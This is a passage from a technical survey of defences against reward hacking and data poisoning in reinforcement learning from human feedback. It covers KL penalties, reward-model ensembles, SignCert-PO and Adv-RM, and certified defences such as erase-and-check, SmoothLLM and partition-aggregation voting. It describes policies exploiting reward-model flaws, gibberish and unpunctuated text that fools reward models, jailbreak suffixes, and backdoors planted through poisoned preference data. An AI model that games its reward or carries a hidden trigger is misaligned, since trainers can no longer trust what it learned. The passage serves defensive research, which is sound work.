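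Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best penalised policy chooses A 73% of the time. The worst permitted adversary lowers A's reward by 0.38 and raises B's by 0.62, so both are worth 0.62. Shifting towards either response would then not increase the policy's expected reward, as expected at a Nash equilibrium. The penalised objective is also 0.62, and the policy's expected true reward is at least this high for every reward function the adversary could have produced.

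The constraint limits how far the adversary can lower the reward of responses that the reward model overrates. If a group of such responses makes up a share $q$ of the reference model's output, the limit is $\beta \log(1/q)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is 9.2 for a group with a probability of $10^{-40}$, but only 0.16 for a group that makes up 20% of the output. The KL penalty therefore protects well against large errors on very rare responses and poorly against common biases, such as a preference for long answers.

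Maximum-entropy learning is an older, related defence that rewards a policy for staying random instead of staying near a reference model. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) analysed its robustness in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that plots in that paper suggest such a policy isn't robust even to the reward it was trained on, and that more randomness might make things worse. They get the opposite and more natural result by measuring the divergence from a uniform policy instead of the entropy. The two measures differ only by a constant, which shifts the guarantee but doesn't affect the best policy.

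*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) also proves a converse, that for any set of reward functions, some single reward makes maximum-entropy learning produce the robust policy. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's own probabilities, so computing it requires solving the robust problem first, which limits the result's usefulness.

### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee can be restated for a known type of error. Let the reward model's score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ the error. Choosing $\Delta = X - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{X/\beta}]$ satisfies the constraint exactly, which gives

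$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{X/\beta}\right]$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the last term is $s^2/(2\beta)$. With $s = 1$, it is 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a weaker penalty gives a weaker guarantee. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, the last term is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

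Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is a real failure and not just a weak bound. For heavy-tailed errors, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, whose true quality is no better than the reference model's. Suppose that a share $t^{-3}$ of the reference model's responses have an error above $t$:

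| Error threshold $t$ | Share under the reference model | Share under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | at least 10 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are as good as before, and the rest receive an enormous undeserved score. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average error by at most 0.024.

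Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises true quality $V$ without limit if the errors $X$ have light tails and are independent of $V$, and $V$ has no upper limit. For normal distributions, this follows because the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} e^{X/\beta}$, and the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$ when $V$ and $X$ are independent.

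Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems to fail in practice. Selecting for high scores can fail to improve quality even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large random errors on responses of middling quality but none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks middling responses with large positive errors, and expected quality ends up at the average.

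"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, though one sample of random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. Using its best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from the reference model of over 13. The paper acknowledges that the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors because its errors are bounded, but a policy can still exploit them.

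### Ensembles

Another way to build a set of plausible rewards is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, using different random starts or different parts of the data. Christiano and colleagues averaged several networks in 2017. Coste and others studied more cautious versions in 2024, which Ono and colleagues describe. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Another, uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), takes the mean score and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

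| Response | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, −0.5 | 1.10 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The mean ranks A higher, while both cautious rules rank B higher. Coste and others found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in experiments that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. However, Eisenstein and others found in the same year that policies still exploited features that all the reward models in an ensemble overrated. If every reward model has learned from the same data that long answers are better, they won't disagree about a long, bad answer.

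Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a larger reward model's score. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from a model trained to provoke disagreement. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add mostly noise early in training and become useful only once the policy starts producing unusual responses.

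### One pessimistic reward for all responses

AdvPO, a 2024 method, uses a single reward model. As Ono and colleagues describe it, AdvPO estimates the uncertainty in the reward model's last layer from that model's training data, then trains the policy against a pessimistic reward within the uncertainty range. This needs less computation than an ensemble of reward models, but developers who use somebody else's reward model often don't have its training data.

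There may also be a deeper problem. Most reward models compute the score as $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of features from the rest of the network and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the last layer. Suppose an adversary may shift $w$ by a vector of length at most ε, with the same shift for every response. The worst shift points directly against the average feature vector, so the objective becomes

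$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\big\|_2$$

minus the usual KL penalty. The correction pushes all responses in one shared direction, whether or not the reward model's verdict on a particular response is reliable. AdvPO shapes its range with the training data, so this formula doesn't describe it exactly, but Ono and colleagues report that its developers also saw excessive pessimism when they allowed for uncertainty in the whole network.

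Applying the worst case to group-relative advantages doesn't help either. They add up to zero for any reward function, so the worst case of their sum is also zero.

### How easily does an advantage change sign?

SignCert-PO, the method of Ono and colleagues, uses a separate adversary for each response. It measures the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign of that response's advantage and so reverse the direction of the update.

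Take a group of $K$ responses with features $h_j$ and mean features $\bar{h}$. If the weights shift by $\delta$, the advantage of response $j$ becomes

$$A_j(w + \delta) = A_j + \delta^\top (h_j - \bar{h})$$

A shift of length ε can change this by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar{h}\|_2$. The smallest shift that can flip the sign, which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius, is therefore

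$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|_2}$$

A response has a small radius if its score is close to the group's average or if its features are unusual. SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case within ε, which amounts to multiplying it by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. For two responses with a feature deviation of 2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| Advantage | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
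|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |

Both advantages fall by 0.2. The first response still becomes more likely, but more slowly, while the second becomes less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The rule also works in the other direction, so an advantage of −0.1 with the same features becomes +0.1. If the sign is uncertain, the natural precaution is to ignore the response by setting its advantage to zero, but this method reverses the sign and trains on the result.

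Reversals are also common. The method sets ε at a chosen percentile of the radii in each batch. The best setting in the main experiment was the 40th percentile, which reverses the update for about 40% of responses in every batch, however accurate the reward model is.

### What "certified" covers

The word "certified" comes from randomised smoothing, and the formula is exact for changes of limited size to the weights of the reward model's last layer. Ono and colleagues prove that the corresponding radius for the whole network, approximated for small changes, is never larger and may be smaller. A change spread over all layers might therefore flip a sign even if it is smaller than the certified radius. In their tests, responses with a larger radius kept their sign more often when random noise disturbed the whole network, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This is evidence, though not proof, that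 the radius is useful for ranking responses.

The certificate also doesn't show that the sign of the advantage is correct. Suppose a reward model overrates a flattering response, with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature deviation of 0.5. The radius is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the update keeps 90% of its weight. A large radius shows only that reward models with similar last layers would make the same mistake. And since $\epsilon$ changes from batch to batch, there is no fixed budget within which the finished policy would be safe.

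### Results with a stand-in for human judgement

Ono and colleagues used a common test design from Gao and others, in which a strong "gold" model stands in for the true reward. They trained a smaller reward model on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, trained the policy against the smaller model, and evaluated the result with the gold model. The gold model was a reward model with 8 billion parameters for the smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones, and no people judged the outputs.

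The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the dataset. The first four columns cover summarising Reddit posts, and the last two cover following general instructions. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) tries to keep the policy to responses it was already likely to give.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
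|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO (three reward models) | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

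SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns, although some of its leads are within the variation between runs. In the remaining column, BSPO does much better than SignCert-PO, and plain Dr. GRPO roughly matches it. The ensemble does worse than no defence in all four summarisation tests, and using larger reward models in the ensemble doesn't help for Pythia 1B. SignCert-PO adds almost no training time.

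The largest gain, from 21.0% to 60.0% for Pythia 1B, depends on when training stops. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% before reward hacking set in, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would lose only about four points. SignCert-PO's main advantage is that developers don't have to find that moment, which is difficult without access to the true reward. But it doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.001$ instead of 0.01), quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

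Much of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to responses with near-average scores. A version that uses only the size of the advantage, without the features, reached 54.3%.

SignCert-PO can also make results worse. With ten times as many comparisons for the reward model, its best setting reached 77.9%, compared with 55.3% for Dr. GRPO. But with twenty times as many, SignCert-PO reached between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on the setting, compared with 64.1% for Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues attribute the general decline with twenty times as many comparisons to overfitting of the reward model, but this doesn't explain why SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO.

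They also used the gold model to choose every method's settings, on the same prompts as the final evaluation, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. An independent language model, Gemma 3 27B, gave lower win rates for Pythia 1B (43.7% for SignCert-PO and 13.3% for Dr. GRPO) but ranked the methods in the same order. This makes it less likely that SignCert-PO merely exploits quirks of the gold model. They did not test whether people would agree.

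### Training the reward model on its own mistakes

The methods so far take the reward model's errors as given and limit the damage. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the reward model to remove some of the errors. Its attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write bad responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly. Since no formula defines a bad response, a second reward model $R_2$ provides the evidence. The attacker's reward is

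$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and $C$ is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The attacker first has to write something that $R_1$ considers better than average. After that, it mainly gains by writing something that $R_2$ considers terrible, because $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12.

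A filter then keeps only responses that $R_1$ scores above $T(x)$ and for which $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. Each one is paired with an ordinary response that $R_1$ scores above average, and the ordinary response is labelled as preferred. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the procedure once. The new pairs need no human labels, but the method misses bad responses that both reward models score highly, because the attacker is not rewarded for producing them and the filter would discard them.

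Four human annotators judged the attacks, comparing about 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced which response. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher but the annotators preferred the ordinary one.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Training a policy for too long | Replacing words with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
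| Llama Nemotron 70B | 83.0% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron 340B | 78.9% | 17.7% | 17.9% |

The Skywork reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B reward model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B reward model to texts without punctuation. Automatic judges were less reliable than people at assessing these attacks. Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful.

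The evidence for the defence is weaker than the evidence for the attack, because only models judged the policies trained with the improved reward models. In a test with a 70B gold reward model, the best score during training rose only slightly, and the main benefit was less reward hacking afterwards. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, as judged by Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70B reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed (84.0% compared with 83.3%). The whole procedure takes 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial comparisons made the final policy worse.

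After two rounds, the attack no longer worked against the new reward model. The defended KataGo passed the same kind of test before other attackers beat it. A stronger test would use an attacker that searches differently.

### Gibberish with top scores

Adv-RM's attacker starts from a model that writes fluent text, which limits the outputs it is likely to produce. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed substitution to the attacker's tokens before they reach the reward model, so the attacker searches among meaningless texts. It is trained with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, using only the reward model's scores and no KL penalty. The paper doesn't test this attack on reward models trained with Adv-RM.

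The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the gibberish above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Average score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Attacker using one substitution | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Attacker using another substitution | 43.8 | 100% |

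Both attacks also succeeded more than 92% of the time against a similar reward model built on Qwen3. Random gibberish scores badly, so being unfamiliar isn't enough for text to score well. The attacker has to learn particular patterns, and some work only at full length. In one version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while all 2,048 scored over 30. Zhang and colleagues report no human evaluation, but the printed examples are plainly unreadable.

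Random sampling gave no sign of scores like these, and the automated search in the 2024 tests for heavy tails may have been too weak to find them. The result also raises doubts about using gold reward models as substitutes for people, since the one that judged the smaller SignCert-PO policies is an earlier model from the same Skywork series. However, those policies were never trained directly against it.

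In ordinary RLHF, a policy that starts from fluent text would hardly ever sample such gibberish, and the KL penalty discourages it further. Replacing a GPT-5 answer with the best gibberish raises the reward by about 26 points. At $\beta = 0.01$, this gain exceeds the penalty only if the 2,048 tokens have an average surprisal below about 1.3 nats under the reference model, which corresponds to a probability of at least 27% per token. Such predictable text seems unlikely from scraps of code and several languages, although repetition makes a text easier to predict. At $\beta = 0.001$, the limit rises to about 13 nats per token, or a probability of roughly one in 400,000, and the penalty might no longer be enough.

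The penalty offers much less protection against flaws that leave the text readable. A reference model assigns only a somewhat lower probability to text without punctuation, so a slightly higher score can outweigh the penalty. Fixing these errors requires correcting the reward model itself. Adv-RM can correct those that its attacker finds and its second reward model detects.

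## Can certificates for controllers be extended to generated text?

Adversarial training, self-play and Adv-RM can only remove weaknesses that an attacker finds during training. A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has tried. Researchers have certified controllers against false observations and against corrupted training data. The proofs about observations transfer poorly to prompts because they rely on a small distance between inputs. The proofs about training data transfer better because they only require counting examples, and preference comparisons are as easy to count as robot trajectories. Unlike the guarantee for self-play, neither type of proof needs training to reach an equilibrium. Both also concern the policy's behaviour, which SignCert-PO's sign-preservation radius does not.

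### Certifying one action

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied randomised smoothing to policies that choose the action with the highest estimated value. They average each action's value over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which stops the values from changing abruptly when the observation changes. The chosen action then stays the same under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

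$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

With $q_1 = 0.8$, $q_2 = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is 0.029. Within this radius, on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, an attacker could change one pixel by about seven of 255 levels, or every pixel by less than a tenth of a level. More noise increases $\sigma$ but also obscures the screen, which brings $q_1$ and $q_2$ closer together. The best values of $\sigma$ in Pong were between 0.01 and 0.03, while values up to 1 still worked in the road-crossing game Freeway.

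Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods. Zhang and colleagues' smoothness regulariser gave the largest certified radii in Pong, and a method that trains against a worst-case bound on the loss did best in Freeway. Policies from ordinary training and simple adversarial training did worse in Freeway, and adding more noise hardly helped. The regulariser therefore makes a policy easier to certify as well as harder to attack.

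### Certifying a whole episode

A proof about single actions says little about the return if it fails at even one step. It can also be stricter than necessary, since a Pong paddle can safely move the wrong way while the ball is far away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total return directly. Their attacker has a single budget $B$ for the combined length of all perturbations in an episode and can save it for the moments that matter. The policy adds fresh noise to every observation. If it reaches a given score with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any permitted attack it reaches that score with probability at least

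$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

A policy that wins 95% of its games without an attack therefore wins at least 74% under attack when $B = \sigma$, and at least 36% when $B = 2\sigma$.

The proof is harder than for a single image because the attacker can adapt its perturbations to earlier noise, which affects the policy's actions that it observes. The standard theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that an attack shifts the noise by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an adaptive attacker can do no more damage than one that uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. They also constructed a task in which the bound is exact, so improving it requires further assumptions about the task or the policy.

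Kumar and colleagues estimated $p$ from 10,000 episodes per task. In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the return certified against any permitted attack was higher than the return undefended policies got under a practical attack. For a full game of Pong, however, they report that the certificates don't scale with the length of the game. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed calculating the lower bound on the return directly by optimisation.

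Length matters even more if the attacker gets a new budget at every step. In one of CROP's certificates, the attacker may shift each of $H$ observations by up to $\varepsilon$, so the total shift can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. The median return under attack is then at least the return at percentile $\Phi(-\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma)$ without an attack. With $\varepsilon = \sigma/10$, this is the 16th percentile for 100 steps but the 0.08th for 1,000, which is close to the worst return anyone is likely to sample.

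CROP also includes a tree search that avoids this loss. At each state, it works out which actions a perturbation could cause, follows all of them, and takes the lowest return it finds. The search needs a deterministic environment, which single-turn text generation provides, but a language model's vocabulary would make the tree far too large.

### Why Gaussian noise doesn't suit prompts

In principle, the bound of Kumar and colleagues applies to a language model. One can treat the whole response as a single action, add Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings, and have a judge decide whether the response is acceptable. The certificate would then cover the whole response, without a separate proof for each token.

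This would take too much noise. Suppose the model gave an acceptable response in all of 10,000 noisy trials. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 99.97%, and the bound stays above 50% as long as $B$ is below about $3.4\sigma$. Replacing one word moves its embedding by roughly 1.4 times the average embedding length, so covering that change requires a $\sigma$ of at least 0.41 times the average length. Noise of that size is added to every dimension separately. With 4,096 dimensions, a common number for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the noise on each token would be about 26 times as long as the embedding, and the model could hardly read the prompt. Even then, the certificate wouldn't cover added tokens.

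### Deleting and altering text

Researchers have therefore replaced Gaussian noise with edits to the text. Kumar also led the work on erase-and-check, a 2023 method that deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time. A classifier called a safety filter labels the full prompt and each shortened version as harmful or harmless. The method blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

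Suppose a defence erases up to $d$ tokens from the end of a request, one at a time, and blocks the request if a filter flags the full text or any shortened version. If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original request. If the filter recognises 95% of plain harmful requests, the defence will therefore block at least 95% of the same requests with any such suffix. This proof does not require a way to measure distance between texts.

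Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 filter runs, which is practical. Covering tokens inserted anywhere is much harder. A 50-token prompt has 20,876 versions to check if up to three of its tokens may be the attacker's, and about $10^{14}$ if up to 20 may be. Every check can also raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 1% of the time and the errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because similar texts tend to get the same label.

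SmoothLLM, which Robey and others proposed in the same year, is closer to randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked and returns a response that agrees with the result. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. That assumption is plausible for the suffixes GCG finds, which are usually fragile strings of symbols.

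Majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If random changes defeat an attack in 70% of copies, a majority of 11 copies defeats it 92% of the time. If they defeat it in only 30%, the majority does so 8% of the time, so the vote makes the attack more reliable. A jailbreak in ordinary English can survive a few typing errors. The guarantee therefore depends on how fragile the attack is, which a defender can't know for attacks that don't exist yet.

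Neither guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request. PAIR does this, and the language-model search in Nasr and colleagues (2025) can too.

Certificates are easier to obtain when the input consists of separate documents. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and others for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model reads each document separately, and the method combines its predictions for the next token. It writes a token only when that token has a clear lead, so a few planted documents can't change the output. The attacker's budget is the number of documents they can plant.

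### Bounds that widen inside the network

Another way to certify a response to a changed input is to pass a range of inputs through the network. At each layer, the method calculates an interval that contains every value the layer could produce. If the best action still scores highest for all values in the final interval, no input in the range can change it. The convex relaxation used by Zhang and colleagues is a tighter version of this method. Researchers including Huang and others (2019) have used intervals to verify that text classifiers are robust to symbol substitutions.

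However, interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and language models have dozens of layers that repeatedly combine values derived from the same tokens. This was already a problem in control, where Wu and colleagues note that CARRL, which chooses actions using lower bounds on their values, suits only environments with few input dimensions.

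The task is harder still for free text, because at every position one token has to score higher than all the others throughout the range.

Propagating bounds through training has similar problems. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* that existing bounds on a network's weights under poisoning become useless within a few training iterations, and that researchers have tested them only on small networks. The methods that certify generated text count votes instead, which works whatever happens inside the models.

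### Certificates for poisoned trajectories

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded trajectories, without further contact with the environment. An attacker who can alter the recordings can change the policy. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts Levine and Feizi's defence for classifiers. It divides the trajectories into separate parts, trains one policy on each, and has the policies vote on every action. It assigns each trajectory to a part based on that trajectory's own content, so changing one trajectory doesn't move the others.

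Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one policy. In the worst case, that policy switches its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The leading action is therefore safe against $K$ changes if its lead is larger than $2K$. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another, possibly in a different part.

COPA can also combine votes from several recent states, since good actions in a game are often similar from one moment to the next. This helps at critical states where the vote is close, but it wouldn't help with text, because a vote for one token is hardly evidence about which token should follow it.

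To certify the return, COPA searches all the trajectories that poisoned votes could cause. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that the growth of this search tree limited COPA to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in another Atari game, Breakout, compared with normal lengths of 2,000 and 600. Their own method avoids the search by adding noise during training. It uses differential privacy, a technique for training on personal data that limits how much any one example can influence the result. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, the expected return after poisoning is at least

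$$J(\tilde{\pi}) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - b\delta\big)$$

where $\pi$ comes from clean data and $\tilde{\pi}$ from poisoned data. The numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how far the attacker's changes can shift the probabilities of different training outcomes. They shrink with more noise and grow with the number of changed examples. For $J(\pi) = 90$, $b = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the guaranteed return is 54.5.

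This works for continuous actions and random environments, which COPA doesn't support. On Half Cheetah, the average return was 96.47 without training noise and fell to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels of 1, 2 and 3, a loss of 6% to 14%. In Breakout, the loss was much larger for one algorithm, whose score fell from 389.3 to 102.7 at the highest noise level. The Half Cheetah returns are evidently on a different scale from those in the SA-PPO experiments, which were in the thousands.

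In Freeway, policies with about the same score as COPA's (16.6 compared with 16.4) kept their action despite an average of 58.7 changed trajectories, compared with 10.1 for COPA. Liu and colleagues also report that their method tolerates poisoning of 7.17% of the trajectories before the guaranteed return falls by half, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The 0.008% figure looks like a mistake, since it amounts to less than a tenth of one trajectory out of 976.

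Differential privacy could give language models a more useful guarantee than a bound on average return, because it also limits the probability of any particular outcome, including a harmful response to a prompt with a secret trigger. If clean training would produce that response with probability 0.1%, then with $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, poisoned training would produce it with probability at most 0.84%. That figure is an average over the random noise in training, so one finished model could still be much more likely to produce it. Liu and colleagues tested only games and a simulated robot, which does not establish how much noise a language model could tolerate.

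### Splitting the preference data

Ghitu and Wicker apply the voting defence to language models. They divide the training data into $S$ parts, fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each, and let the copies vote on every token. A token with a lead of at least $2k + 1$ votes is certified against $k$ changed examples.

With 20 models, the lead is at most 20, so $2k + 1 \le 20$ and $k$ is at most 9. After nine models switch to the runner-up, the original token still wins by 11 votes to 9. A tenth switch would produce a tie. Changes are defined as in COPA, where replacing an example counts as two changes, so nine changes cover only four replacements. Flipping a preference label also counts as a replacement, but it affects only one model if the assignment to parts ignores the labels, as in the classifier method that Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe.

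The rule holds even if the observed data are poisoned. If the attacker made at most $k$ changes and the resulting ensemble gives a token a lead of $2k + 1$, then an ensemble trained on clean data would have chosen the same token. This guarantee applies to each prompt separately, including prompts with a trigger, so it protects against backdoors in a way that a guarantee about average return can't.

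The proof for one token holds only if the text before it is unchanged, so Ghitu and Wicker have every model continue from the same text after the ensemble chooses each token. If the attacker can't change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would without an attack. If the attacker can't change the second token either, the same is true of the third vote, and so on. The certificate for a whole passage is therefore the smallest certificate among its tokens.

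### Unchanged text and excluded text

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability from validity. A response is stable if no permitted attack can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no permitted attack can produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 11 models begin their answer with "I", nine with "Sorry" and none with "Sure". The lead is only two votes, so stability can't be certified against even one change. But to make "Sure" win, an attacker would have to take votes from both other tokens. After six changes, the best they can achieve is 7, 7 and 6, so "Sure" still loses.

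The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm calculates how many votes an attacker must move to make a chosen token win. To certify against a longer harmful text, it places the beginning of that text after the prompt and checks whether the next harmful token could win.

The main experiments used DPO on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, split into 20 parts. In the table, "stable length" is the average number of initial tokens that an attacker can't change, and "excluded length" is the average length over which the attacker can't force the listed harmful response. The stability results use a run-off, in which the models choose between the two leading tokens.

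| Model | First token stable, $k=9$ | Stable length, $k=1$ | Stable length, $k=9$ | Excluded length, $k=1$ | Excluded length, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 62.0% | 8.1 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42.4% | 8.3 | 0.8 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.3 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

With one changed example, the text is guaranteed to stay the same for only about eight tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence. With nine changed examples, the guarantee often doesn't cover even the first token.

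The paper's more impressive claim, that over 90% of first tokens remain valid at $k = 9$, comes from a collective certificate for 100 prompts at a time. An attacker who wants to change many answers has to use the same few corrupted models for all of them, which limits how many can change. An attacker who targets one prompt doesn't face this limit, and the ordinary certificate for single prompts covers only 26% to 55% of first tokens at $k = 9$. The collective formula also appears to contain an error. As printed, it maximises the share of prompts that the attacker changes, but the theorem uses the result as the share that stays the same.

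The models can also vote on five-token phrases instead of single tokens, which cuts the computation for validity checks to about a fifth. Later phrases were then harder to change than early ones. Ghitu and Wicker attribute this to the models' tendency to settle into standard refusals, which grows stronger when each model is trained on less data. Some of the certified robustness therefore comes from the models giving uniform answers.

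An ensemble that learned nothing from the fine-tuning data would have a perfect certificate, because changing the data would have no effect. A certified radius therefore means little without a measure of what the models learned. The paper reports accuracy for an experiment on choosing software tools, which used 500 models and 50,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 40% without fine-tuning to 67%, and the median certificate covered 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data. However, each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. For the models trained on preferences, the paper gives no comparable score for answer quality.

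### A backdoor test beyond the certificate

Ghitu and Wicker also tested an actual backdoor attack. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. Attack success here means the increase in how often the target appears. In the three cases where the attack worked best on a single model, the ensemble reduced its success as follows:

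| Model and target | Single model | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 1B, Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |

The paper bases its claim of a fall from 40–48% to below 6% on these figures. The certificate can't explain the improvement because it covers at most nine changes, while an attacker who alters 10% of such a large dataset will almost certainly reach all 20 parts. Voting probably helps by removing words that only a minority of the models choose. The amount of training may also matter. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for only 250, so the members had less opportunity to learn the backdoor. Testing a single model after 250 steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

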